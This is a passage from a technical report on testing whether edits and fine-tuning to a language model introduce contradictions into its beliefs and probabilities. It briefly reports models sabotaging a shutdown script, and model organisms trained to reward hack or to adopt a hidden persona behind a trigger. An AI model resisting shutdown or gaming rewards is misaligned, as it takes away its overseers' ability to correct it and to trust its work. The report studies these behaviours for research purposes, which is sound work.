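A model can fail a consequence test because it lacks the second fact that the question needs, or because it cannot combine two facts that it has. To separate these failures from contradictions, the tester has to ask about each step as well as the whole question. Here are some possible answers after the edit that makes Sunak prime minister:

| Who is prime minister? | Who is Sunak's wife? | Who is the prime minister's wife? | Diagnosis |
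|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak | Akshata Murty | Akshata Murty | The edit has spread |
| Sunak | Akshata Murty | Carrie Johnson | Contradiction |
| Sunak | Akshata Murty | Doesn't know | The model fails to combine the facts |
| Sunak | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | The model lacks the second fact |
| Sunak | Doesn't know | Carrie Johnson | Undecided |
| Johnson | Akshata Murty | Carrie Johnson | The edit has failed |

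In the undecided case, the answers imply that Sunak is married to Carrie Johnson, which is false but consistent. The tester has to ask who Carrie Johnson's husband is, and if the answer is Boris Johnson, the model's answers contradict each other. The answers in the second row are contradictory even if the model only failed to combine facts, because all three cannot be true of one prime minister with one wife. The cause still matters for deciding what to repair.

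Testing a model before editing shows how well it can already combine facts. Unedited GPT-J answered only a little over 40% of MQuAKE's multi-step questions, although Zhong and colleagues had chosen facts that it could recall one at a time. The drop to under 10% after editing is evidence about editing, but the earlier failures are not. To exclude those failures, a tester can limit the consequence tests to chains that the original model completed with the old facts.

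These tests also need a definite right answer. Consequences that are only probable call for measuring the model's credences instead.

### Asking the opposite question

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model will affirm an edited claim and also deny it, which RippleEdits and MQuAKE were not designed to test. They edited models with either a positive statement or the same statement with "not" added, then asked each model to complete both. In one example, the edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The table gives the results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, after 2,000 edits from a version of CounterFact.

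| Statement used for the edit | Prompt | Is "English" consistent with the edit? | Completions with the edit's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother tongue is English | Her mother tongue is | Yes | 95.6% |
| Her mother tongue is English | Her mother tongue is not | No | 73.1% |
| Her mother tongue is not English | Her mother tongue is not | Yes | 96.0% |
| Her mother tongue is not English | Her mother tongue is | No | 83.0% |

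Where the edit and the prompt agree, Liu and colleagues call the percentage efficacy. Where they disagree, they call it hallucination. Their "rectified efficacy" is the difference:

$$\text{rectified efficacy} = \text{efficacy} - \text{hallucination}.$$

The differences between each of the two efficacy scores and each of the two hallucination scores are 22.5, 12.6, 22.9 and 13.0 points. They average 17.8 points, for a method whose ordinary efficacy is 95.6%.

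The 95.6% and the 73.1% come from a single edited model, so a tester can use them to bound the number of contradictions. Only 4.4% of the edits failed on the positive prompt, so at least 73.1 − 4.4 = 68.7% of them produced the target on both prompts. The model therefore completed both "is" and "is not" with the same word for at least 1,374 of the 2,000 facts. The difference of 12.6 compares models edited with opposite statements. It shows that the wording of the edit mattered little, but it does not count contradictions within a model.

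Liu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the edit takes a shortcut, linking the name "Darrieux" to the word "English" largely regardless of the words between them. The design of locate-then-edit methods makes this plausible. The edited models process text from left to right, so their internal state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The positive and negative edits therefore write to the same key, and in both cases the method searches for a value that makes "English" more likely, with no penalty for "English" where the answer should be something else.

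The results differ by dataset, although the paper claims that all nine methods collapse on all four. After a positive edit, Llama 3 completed the negated prompt with the target in 67% to 77% of cases on the CounterFact data, depending on the method, 83% to 89% on zsRE and 52% to 65% on MQuAKE, but only 4% to 8% on WikiCounterfact. The edits were less successful on WikiCounterfact, but after AlphaEdit the model still produced the target for 65.4% of positive prompts and 4.2% of negated ones, a gap that a shortcut ignoring "not" altogether would not produce.

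The scores are also hard to interpret because the main results do not include the unedited models. An unedited model might complete "Her mother tongue is not" with "French", either because it handles negation badly or because people often write such sentences to correct a mistake. If an unedited model repeated the true answer after "not" 60% of the time, most of AlphaEdit's 73.1% would reflect a weakness that existed before editing, not a contradiction that editing introduced. Testing after a single edit would help too, since 2,000 edits to one model may have damaged its handling of negation.

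A second test replaces the unfinished negative sentence with a true-or-false question. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true. On the CounterFact data, the nine methods produced the target for 65% to 94% of ordinary prompts, but the model judged only 27% to 37% of the edited statements correctly. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the low scores suggest that the model often rejected the edited statement, as it would if it still relied on the old fact. To confirm that it does, a tester would also need to ask about the old statement, because a model that calls everything false would also score low.

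### Damage to facts with no logical link

An edit can also make the model wrong about facts that should not change. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an edit changes the model's answer from no to yes on whether the basketball player Klay Thompson has ever changed teams. This implies nothing about his teammate Stephen Curry. Before the edit, the model correctly answered that Curry had played only for the Golden State Warriors. Afterwards, it answered that Curry had won championships with the Warriors in 2015 and 2017 and with the Toronto Raptors in 2019.

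The standard scores for edit success and locality were both a perfect 1.0. Such scores often measure only the start of an answer, and both answers about Curry began with the name of his team. If the edited model still generates the claim that Curry never left the Warriors when the prompt is worded differently, the edit has introduced a contradiction that no test of the edit's consequences would find.

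The mathematics of these edits explains why damage need not follow logic. Take ROME's formula from the start of this report, where $k_*$ is the key of the edited subject and $v_*$ the new value. For any other key $k$, the layer's output changes by

$$(\hat W - W)k = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

The fraction measures how much the other key overlaps with the edited one. If it is 0.1 for Curry, his output shifts by a tenth of the change made for Thompson. The output stays unchanged only if the fraction is exactly zero, and the formula does not depend on whether one fact implies the other. Gu and colleagues derive a similar result for the wider family of methods that includes MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The formula shows that interference is possible but not how often it matters, because a small shift may not change an answer.

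To check whether people would notice the damage, Gu and colleagues had human judges rate answers to 20 edited questions and related questions on a scale from 0 to 5. After edits with AlphaEdit, the average fell from 3.90 to 3.50 on the edited questions, and from 3.75 to 3.55 and from 3.60 to 2.90 on two sets of related ones, even though AlphaEdit's success and locality scores were both above 96%. MEMIT and ROME also lowered all three averages. However, the scores before editing already ranged from 3.05 for the ROME comparison to 3.90 for AlphaEdit on the edited questions. Because there were so few questions and the starting scores differed so much, the ratings are better evidence that editing does harm than of which method does the least harm.

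Another of their experiments casts doubt on the standard locality score. They removed the term in ROME's objective that is meant to keep the model's understanding of the subject stable, and locality on zsRE fell only from 98.39% to 98.28%. Either the term has almost no effect in a single edit, or zsRE's unrelated questions did not detect its effect.

Locality tests should therefore include facts that are close to the edit in the model's representation, even if they have no logical link to it. For Thompson, these would include his teammates' careers and other facts about him. With access to the weights, a tester can compute the keys for a large pool of facts and choose those nearest to the edited one. Huang and colleagues' results support this approach. When they sorted edits into thirds by how close their keys were to the keys of facts that should not change, the closest third destroyed more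 of those facts. The clearest sign of risk was dense clustering among the keys of the facts that should not change. These are correlations in one model, GPT-J, but they are a better guide than choosing facts at random. Some random facts are still useful for detecting general damage.

The tester should ask only about facts that the original model gets right, or at least report the original model's score. After 500 edits to LLaDA, Park and Jo measured a locality score of 19.2%, but the unedited model had scored only 17.7%. Most of the wrong answers concerned facts that the model could not produce before the edits. Finally, the tester has to read the whole answer. In the Curry example, the first few words were right and the false claim about Toronto came at the end.

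## Checking the model's probabilities against logic and evidence

Consequence and locality tests mark each answer right or wrong, so they miss contradictions between the probabilities a model gives to related claims. Suppose that after the tower edit, a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and 0.6 to the claim that it is in Italy. It would answer yes to both questions and pass both tests. But if it also gives a probability of 1 to the claim that Rome is in Italy, its probabilities conflict, because the tower must be at least as likely to be in Italy as in Rome.

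Degrees of belief matter even more when a consequence of an edit is only probable. For example, changing where a person studied makes some occupations more likely.

### The rules

A model's credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Most of these laws relate credences to each other, so a tester can check them without an answer key. In the table, $A$ is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", with credence 0.9, and $B$ is "The Louvre is in Paris", with credence 0.8.

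| Rule | In symbols | What it requires here |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $p(\text{not } A) = 1 - p(A)$ | 0.1 for "The tower is not in Rome" |
| "A and B" | $\max(0,\, p(A)+p(B)-1) \le p(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(p(A),\, p(B))$ | Between 0.7 and 0.8 |
| "A or B" | $\max(p(A),\, p(B)) \le p(A \text{ or } B) \le \min(1,\, p(A)+p(B))$ | Between 0.9 and 1 |
| Truth | $p(\text{"}A\text{ is true"}) = p(A)$ | 0.9 for "It is true that the tower is in Rome" |
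| Exclusive options | The credences add up to 1 | 0.1 for Paris and everywhere else combined |
| Total probability | $p(X) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(X \mid z)$ | 0.92 for Italy, if the model gives Italy 1 supposing the tower is in Rome and 0.2 supposing it is not |

The probability of "A and B" is at least 0.7. $A$ is false with probability 0.1 and $B$ with probability 0.2, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.3.

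### Reading a credence from a model

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the simplest way to get a credence is to read it from there. The tester gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and records the probability of "Rome". For a whole claim, the tester can ask a yes-or-no question and compare the two answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.54, "no" has 0.36 and other tokens share the remaining 0.10, the credence is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. (Hofweber and colleagues note that it is unclear what a credence would be for a language model in the first place.)

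This reading is unreliable when the model splits its probability between several wordings of one answer, such as "Rome" and "Roma". The most probable first token may also differ from the answer the model would go on to write.

Models can express doubt through token probabilities or in words. Hase and colleagues point out that a model could show 80% confidence by giving "Rome" a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability of 1 to "Rome, I am 80% sure of it". An edit that raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.8 to 0.95 may not change what the model writes about its confidence. In the second case, "Rome" already has a probability of 1, so a tester who reads only that number would think the model was certain. Researchers don't know which method a given model uses, and training on human ratings may have moved some models from one to the other.

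Credences read from the first token and credences the model writes as numbers can err in opposite directions. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. They used 160 texts with three possible labels each, which gave 480 pairs of questions. The two credences in a pair should add up to 1. When the researchers read them from the first token, the sum fell short of 1 by 0.264 on average, and the model answered no to both questions in 196 pairs. When the model wrote its probabilities as numbers, the sum exceeded 1 by 0.054 on average, and the model answered yes to both questions in 47 pairs and no to both in 10. The written numbers were also coarse, and 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05.

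A tester should therefore read credences the same way before and after an update, and preferably both ways each time. A contradiction that appears in only one reading may come from how the tester read the credence.

### A world with known right answers

A tester needs to know everything a model has learned to determine how much an edit should change the probability the model assigns to a claim. For *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues therefore wrote the training text themselves and trained a model on nothing else.

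The dataset contains 100,000 facts from Wikidata, covering ten relations and written as bare triples such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". Five of the relations influence the other five. For example, education affects occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship. About 20% of the facts depend on another fact in this way, and the model has to memorise the rest.

The researchers deliberately made the corpus noisy. For each subject and relation, they drew ten objects at random, with the most probable one making up at least six of the ten, so some sentences about Arthur Green name a different school. They also wrote sentences that call a triple true or false, or that combine triples with "and", "or" and "not". The corpus had 204 million tokens. A model with 83 million weights, trained from scratch on about five passes through it, memorised more than 90% of the facts.

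The standard of comparison is a Bayesian model that learns by counting. It starts with one imaginary observation of each possible object, so that nothing has a probability of zero, and adds the observations in the corpus. If $n_o$ is the number of times object $o$ appears with subject $s$ and relation $r$, then

$$p(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}.$$

For a fact that depends on another, such as occupation, it applies the rule of total probability:

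$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u).$$

Here $u$ marks the upstream fact (education) and $d$ the downstream one (occupation). The first term on the right comes from everyone in the corpus who attended each university, and the second from the corpus's information about this person.

The Bayesian model represents an edit as extra observations of the new fact. For the reported results, Hase and colleagues used the fewest observations that give the new fact a probability of at least 0.95.

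### A worked example

Suppose there are three universities, and the corpus places a person at the first in eight sentences, at the second in two and at the third in none. An edit then says that the person attended the second. With one imaginary observation each, the counts before the edit are 9, 3 and 1, out of 13. To lift the second university to 0.95, the edit needs a weight $n$ for which

$$\frac{3 + n}{13 + n} = 0.95, \qquad \text{so } n = 187.$$

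The edit therefore counts as 187 new sentences, while the original corpus had ten. Now suppose that 70% of people from the second university are architects, as are 10% of people from each of the others.

| | First university | Second university | Third university | Person is an architect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 9/13 = 0.69 | 3/13 = 0.23 | 1/13 = 0.08 | 0.23 × 0.7 + 0.77 × 0.1 ≈ 0.24 |
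| After the edit | 9/200 = 0.045 | 190/200 = 0.95 | 1/200 = 0.005 | 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67 |

If a language model gives a 0.95 probability that the person graduated from the new university but leaves the probability of "architect" at 0.24, that probability is 0.43 too low. If the model also still gives a 70% probability that a graduate of that university is an architect, its probabilities contradict each other, because the probability of "architect" must then be at least 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665.

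A test that scores answers only as right or wrong would catch a failure to update here, since "architect" should become the most likely occupation. But suppose that only 40% of the second university's graduates were architects and half were engineers, and that "engineer" was already the most likely answer. The credence in "architect" should then rise from 0.17 to about 0.39, but "engineer" would remain the most likely answer, so a model whose credences didn't change would still pass.

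### What the edits did

Hase and colleagues generated 5,000 test cases. They edited the language model with rank-one LoRA adapters in the MLP modules, training each for 40 steps. This method is very similar to ROME. The table covers the edits that should change the answer to a downstream question. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the language model and the Bayesian model give the same answer. Probability error is the average distance between their probabilities, and rule error is the average amount by which the language model breaks a rule.

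| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy, downstream fact | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, same relation for another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Probability error, edited fact | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Probability error, downstream fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Rule error, "A" against "A is true" | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Rule error, "not" | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Rule error, "and" | 0.34 | 0.34 |
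| Rule error, "or" | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The edits changed the right answers about occupations, so a model that always kept its old answers would also score close to zero. The fall from 0.97 to 0.01 therefore does not mean that the edits damaged what the model knew. In one case, an edit moved a woman named Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new university but did not update her occupation.

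Averaging over all edits hides most of this failure, because most edits don't change the correct downstream answer. On average, downstream accuracy falls only from 0.93 to 0.76, and probability error rises only from 0.24 to 0.27. If accuracy stayed at about 0.92 on the edits that don't change the correct answer, then roughly 18% of all edits should have changed a downstream answer.

Even before the edits, the model chose the right downstream answer 97% of the time, but its probabilities were off by 0.34 on average. Some of this error comes from using the Bayesian model as the standard. In the university example, a language model that exactly matched the corpus would give the first university 0.8, while the Bayesian model gives it 0.69 because of the imaginary observations.

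The model's errors with "not", "and" and "or" mostly predate the edits. After the edits, it did clearly worse only on the rule about "A is true". This is expected from the training objective, which makes "San Salvador University" more probable after "Grace Stone Coates educated at" but includes no sentence ending in "is true". The edited model completes the sentence with the new university but does not treat the completed sentence as true.

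The tests of "and" and "or" are also stricter than the laws of probability. They require $p(A \text{ and } B) = p(A)\,p(B)$, which holds only if the two claims are independent. If each claim has a credence of 0.5, the laws allow anything from 0 to 0.5 for "A and B", but the test accepts only 0.25. The second claim was chosen at random, so independence is usually a reasonable assumption, but part of the measured error could come from claims that are related.

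Hase and colleagues caution that their model is small and lacks some basic logical abilities of larger ones. It memorised sentences with "and", "or" and "not" but apparently did not learn what those words mean. A larger model might do better both before and after an edit, so the results are best treated as a demonstration of the method. However, LLaMA2-7B's low composition scores after ROME and MEMIT edits suggest that edits can also fail to spread to related facts in larger models.

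### Comparing a model with its own earlier credences

Nobody can build such a counting model for an ordinary language model, whose training text is far too large and varied. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, compare a model with its own earlier credences instead. If $E$ is the new fact, conditionalization requires that

$$p_{\text{after}}(X) = p_{\text{before}}(X \mid E).$$

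For the tower edit, a tester would ask the original model how likely the tower is to be in Italy, supposing that it is in Rome. The tester would then ask the edited model how likely the tower is to be in Italy, with no supposition. If the first answer is 0.95 and the second is 0.3, the edit has failed, judged by the original model's conditional probability.

This test takes the model's background beliefs into account and needs no outside answer key. But a model that reasoned badly before the edit passes if it reaches the same bad conclusion afterwards. A large model might also treat the supposition as the start of a story, and its answer would then be a poor guide to what it should believe after an edit.

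Betz and Richardson tested the idea on 60 models that they trained from scratch in an artificial language. Every sentence in it gives the order of two objects out of 200, as in "a comes before b". To read a credence, they hid the word for the relation and recorded the probability that the model gave to each way of filling the gap. They then checked rules such as negation, and a rule for chains. If a model has credence 0.9 that a comes before b and 0.8 that b comes before c, its credence that a comes before c should be at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. (The laws of probability alone require only 0.70.)

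The trained models were inconsistent, even though each model's training text was written by 15 simulated authors who each had consistent beliefs. An earlier study of the same language, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, traces this to a kind of voting. Suppose one author holds the order a, b, c, another b, c, a, and a third c, a, b. Two put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a. A model that follows the majority on each sentence ends up with a circular order, which no author believes. The more the authors disagreed, the more incoherent the model became.

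Betz and Richardson's remedy was self-training, in which the model writes texts starting from its strongest beliefs and then trains on them, along with some of the original corpus. This made its credences more coherent. The researchers then introduced a statement that contradicted something all the authors in the corpus had agreed on. Models that kept training on their own texts adjusted their other credences in rough agreement with conditionalization. Control runs without self-training, one of which trained on the new statement alone, showed that self-training was important for keeping the credences coherent.

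These models had been updated, so the result is directly relevant to introduced contradictions. It suggests that a network trained only to fill in words can infer the consequences of a new fact if further training allows it to, which a brief edit does not. But a language about the order of 200 objects involves only a few kinds of inference, and a general model trained on its own texts might just as easily reinforce its mistakes.

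### Tests of current models

Several studies from 2026 test whether existing models follow the rules of probability, without updating the models. They show how much incoherence a tester might find before making any edit.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether a model's probabilities follow the rule of total probability. A typical item shows the model a news source's track record and a report from that source. In separate conversations, the model gives the probability that the report is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probabilities that the report is true if the source is careful and if it is careless. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 that the source is careful, 0.9 that the report is true if the source is careful, and 0.5 that it is true if the source is careless. Its probability that the report is true should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 =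 0.74. A direct answer of 0.60 would be incoherent by 14 percentage points.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to satisfying the rule, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap of the seven models, at 0.37 in log-odds, or about nine percentage points for claims near 50%. All seven did well on simple calculations where the item stated every number. The gaps were largest when a claim had several linked parts and the evidence was described in words, such as "most sources are careful".

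Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from incoherent judgments. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds. Gemini's gaps tended to persist when the wording changed, while GLM's mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's problem. Testers looking for introduced contradictions need to make the same distinction, because an update can make answers less stable without creating a new conflict between the model's beliefs.

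Within each model, larger gaps correlated with less accurate answers (0.40 to 0.62), so a gap can flag an unreliable answer even when the right answer is unknown. It does not show which number is wrong. Gemini's direct answer was usually less accurate than the one calculated from the parts, and the reverse was true for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro. After an edit to a person's education, a similar gap could mean that the edit had not changed the model's credence about the person's occupation, or that it had disturbed the model's credences about the university's graduates.

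The method could be applied directly to such edits, since it uses the same rule as the university example. But Potash's results don't show whether it would work on them, because the models drew their probabilities from records in the prompt rather than from facts stored in their weights.

Li and colleagues also put their labelling questions to Jev, a commercial model that outputs a probability instead of text. Its probabilities for statements and their negations were much more coherent than Qwen3.8-27B's, with an average error of 0.064. But when they asked separately about each of three labels, exactly one of which applied, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. If a model edited to replace Paris with Rome gave 0.80 to Rome, 0.30 to Paris and 0.04 to anywhere else, a tester could easily mistake the whole 0.30 for a remnant of the old fact, when part of it came from a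 general bias towards yes. Asking the same three questions before the edit would reveal that bias.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) combines the results of checking many rules into one sum of money, the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts about stock returns. For example, an agent might have credence 0.7 that the tower is in Rome and 0.5 that it is not. It would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the tower is in Rome, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it isn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $1.20 to receive $1 and loses 20 cents wherever the tower is. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

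They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical links. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. A comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning or editing would therefore need to keep both the claims and the surrounding text the same.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) takes a more general approach. The tester specifies logical constraints that several predictions must satisfy together, then scores the model's probabilities against them. The score is differentiable, so a training procedure could adjust the weights to improve it. In principle, a developer could use the same constraints to test an edit and to repair it.

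### Training on Bayesian answers

Fine-tuning can also make a model better at weighing evidence. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user prefers. The user's tastes in price, duration, stops and departure time stay the same, so a good recommender can infer them gradually.

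One version of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the flights a user actually preferred, and another on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which were sometimes wrong because the program had to guess from limited evidence. The version trained on the program's guesses matched the recommendation prescribed by Bayes' rule 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the user's actual preferences. The original model matched it at close to the one-in-three rate of random guessing.

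A likely reason is that the true answer in an early round often depends on tastes the evidence has not yet revealed. Training on that answer rewards confident guesses, whereas the Bayesian recommendation depends only on what the model has seen. Edits may have a similar problem, because most editing methods train the model to give one answer with near certainty and do not specify how confident it should be about the consequences.

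Tsvilodub and colleagues trained their models in a skill rather than a fact. The evidence about each user was in the prompt, and the researchers did not test whether the training had introduced contradictions into the models' stored knowledge, but one of their findings is relevant to testing for them. They estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activations, then calculated the best recommendation from those estimates. This raised agreement with Bayes' rule by nine points for the model trained on true answers and by two points for the other model. The activations of the model trained on true answers contained information about the user that it did not fully use in its recommendations, so its answers alone understated what it had learned.

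## Detecting self-contradiction in the model's answers

The tests described so far compare short answers or probabilities, and the tester has to decide beforehand which claims to compare. Longer answers can reveal conflicts that the tester didn't anticipate. For example, an edited model might write that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome and, three sentences later, describe its view over the Seine. Longer answers also take more work to check. Most recent research uses another language model, called a judge, to check them, but the judge also makes mistakes.

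### Twenty answers to one question

Researchers often measure consistency by how much a model's answers vary when they repeat a question. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) points out that a coherent model's answers can vary too. One reason is that the prompt may be ambiguous. In an earlier experiment, models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down mid-task, which looked like self-preservation, but most of this behaviour disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. The model may also be indifferent between the options. Models that had to choose which country's citizens to save gave varying answers, but when researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it every time.

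Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions that either involve high stakes or have an obviously better answer. One is whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and another is whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet. Others are about the model itself, such as which tools it has or whether it has goals its developers did not intend. The model is allowed to reason and to answer that a question is unclear. It counts as consistent if it gives that answer every time.

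Each model answers each question 20 times, independently. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the 20 answers together and sorts them into groups. Two answers are incompatible if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both. The judge's instructions warn it not to invent contradictions and to split a group only for a concrete reason. The score for the question is the entropy of the groups,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

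where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Suppose the question is where the Eiffel Tower is, and 10 answers put it in Rome, 6 put it in Paris and 4 claim that it no longer exists. Then

$$H = -(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03.$$

The score is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Since $e^{1.03} \approx 2.8$, these answers are as spread out as 2.8 equally common positions. A set of 20 answers scores 0 if all are compatible, 0.20 if one is incompatible with the other 19, and about 3 if no two are compatible.

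A model that gives the same wrong answer every time also scores 0. A model that answers "Rome" 20 times when asked for the tower's city and "France" 20 times when asked for its country scores 0 too, because the score covers one question at a time. A tester could give the judge both sets of answers, but would first have to suspect that they conflict. The test can also miss a model that contradicts its usual position in only 2% of answers, since 20 samples will include no contradiction about two times in three.

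Ignoring whether answers are right does avoid a problem with the incoherence measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*, another 2026 paper. That measure is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between its answers, so an update that corrected an error could make a model seem less coherent. When Graham and colleagues ran the paper's code on invented data, a model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum, while a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125.

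### What narrow fine-tuning did

The 16 chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats, about what one dissenting answer in 20 on 30% of the questions would produce. Depending on the model, all 20 answers agreed on 71% to 94% of the questions. Part of this consistency may come from the choice of questions, since developers train chat models to handle many of the same topics. Graham and colleagues accept this, and treat a low score as a sign that a model lacks glaring contradictions rather than as proof that it is coherent.

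They also tested model organisms, which here are versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to misbehave so that researchers can study the result. One was trained on answers that contained code with security flaws and never mentioned the flaws. Another learned reward hacking, which means exploiting a task's stated measure of success instead of doing the work. A third, named Wolf, learned harmless-looking biographical details that together match Adolf Hitler. Others learned to give scatological answers or to discuss economics with a left-wing or right-wing slant.

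Fine-tuning raised the average entropy by 0.10 to 0.85 nats. The insecure-code model averaged 0.89 nats, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 kept to one position throughout. Fine-tuning introduced these contradictions, but nobody was training the models to hold one new fact, so the size of the effect may be very different for a factual update.

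A general loss of ability could explain part of the rise in self-contradiction in two models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 94% to 74% in the reward-hacking model and to 78% in the insecure-code model. These were also the two least coherent models. Wolf scored 95% and still contradicted itself more than GPT-4.1 did, so a model can lose coherence without getting worse at school mathematics.

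Wolf also shows that a narrow set of questions can easily mislead. Earlier researchers had asked the model for its name, its parents' names and its birthplace, and reported that it had adopted Hitler's persona. Graham and colleagues found that the model was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked, "Who am I?" This loose association resembles the suspected shortcut from the name "Darrieux" to the word "English" in edited models.

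Adding more reasoning to the training answers lowered entropy by 0.27 nats for insecure code, 0.16 for Wolf and 0.33 for reward hacking, but entropy in all three stayed well above that of the ordinary chat models. Rewriting the economics answers in a chattier style had no clear effect. Mixing in one ordinary example for every slanted one returned the economics models to the original level of coherence.

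This is promising for methods such as synthetic document fine-tuning, which already mixes in ordinary web pages, but the evidence comes from a few training runs on one subject. Ordinary data may also confine a contradiction to certain prompts, where a general test would not find it. Most of the training data for a different version of Wolf was ordinary, and the Hitler answers appeared only after a trigger, but the model still confused its own identity with the user's whenever the trigger was present.

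### Separating scatter from sensitivity to wording

In a smaller experiment, Graham and colleagues asked 20 questions in three ways each, once neutrally and twice with an irrelevant addition such as a promised tip or a threat. They sampled 20 answers per version and divided the total entropy into two parts:

$$H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G \mid V).$$

Here $G$ is the judge's group and $V$ is the version of the question. The second term is the average entropy within one version, and the first is the extra entropy from pooling all three. If a model answers yes all 20 times to two of the versions and no all 20 times to the third, the total is 0.64 nats, all of it due to the wording. If its answers to every version split evenly between yes and no, the total is 0.69 nats, none of it due to the wording.

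The insecure-code and reward-hacking models had total entropies of 0.54 and 0.64 nats, mostly from variation between answers to the same version of a question. Repeating a question therefore produced more inconsistency in these models than adding a bribe or a threat. The ordinary chat models were all below 0.08 nats. The chattier economics models were as stable as the ordinary chat models, unlike in the main experiment, so the effect of style remains unclear.

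### Checking the judge

All these scores depend on how well the judge sorts the answers. Graham and colleagues had it sort every set three times, with the answers in a different order each time. Its sortings agreed 92% of the time on whether a set contained one position or several. The results from a much smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also matched the judge's on 92% of sets. On 87 artificial sets with known groupings, some with a single dissenting answer among 20, the judge made no errors, though real answers are probably harder to sort.

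A fourth check compared the judge's groupings with those of software that groups texts by similarity. The software split 95% of the sets that the judge had split, but this is weak evidence because the software would have split most sets anyway. It found 6.3 groups per set on average, compared with the judge's 1.5.

Errors of this size are too small to explain the difference between 0.06 and 0.89 nats. The judge is a Claude model, but a preference for Claude's writing is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the fine-tuned models and their baseline all come from GPT-4.1. The errors matter more for individual questions. Disagreement on 8% of sets is large when a model seems inconsistent on only 6% to 29% of questions, so a tester who finds one newly inconsistent question after an update should read the answers before blaming the update.

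### Going back on the new fact

Repeated sampling draws each answer independently, but a model can also contradict itself within a single conversation. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) used MEMIT to implant 50 false facts in Llama 2 7B, one at a time. GPT-4 then played a user who approached each fact through related topics without revealing the new answer, and human annotators read the conversations.

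In 38% of the 50 conversations, the edited model gave the new answer, then denied it and returned to the old one. In another 22%, it denied the new answer without settling on either. For example, one edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model described him as a biologist, and its answers about who wrote the novel became confused. With only 50 conversations, the combined rate of 60% could plausibly be from about 46% to 72%. Running the same conversations with the unedited model would provide a baseline.

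Ma and colleagues also ran automated tests on CounterFact edits. MEMIT succeeded on 99.9% of the original prompts. Success fell to 81.2% when the prompt was preceded by a passage about the subject with the old answer removed. When a pronoun also replaced the subject's name in the question, success fell to 39.6%, and the old answer appeared in 27.3% of outputs. The drop is unsurprising because MEMIT stores facts under the subject's name.

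When a user questioned the new fact, success fell to 24.2% and the old answer appeared in 33.9% of outputs. This is harder to interpret, because one of the two challenges suggested the old answer, and models also abandon correct answers under pressure. (Other researchers have gone further and had an opposing model argue against an implanted fact.)

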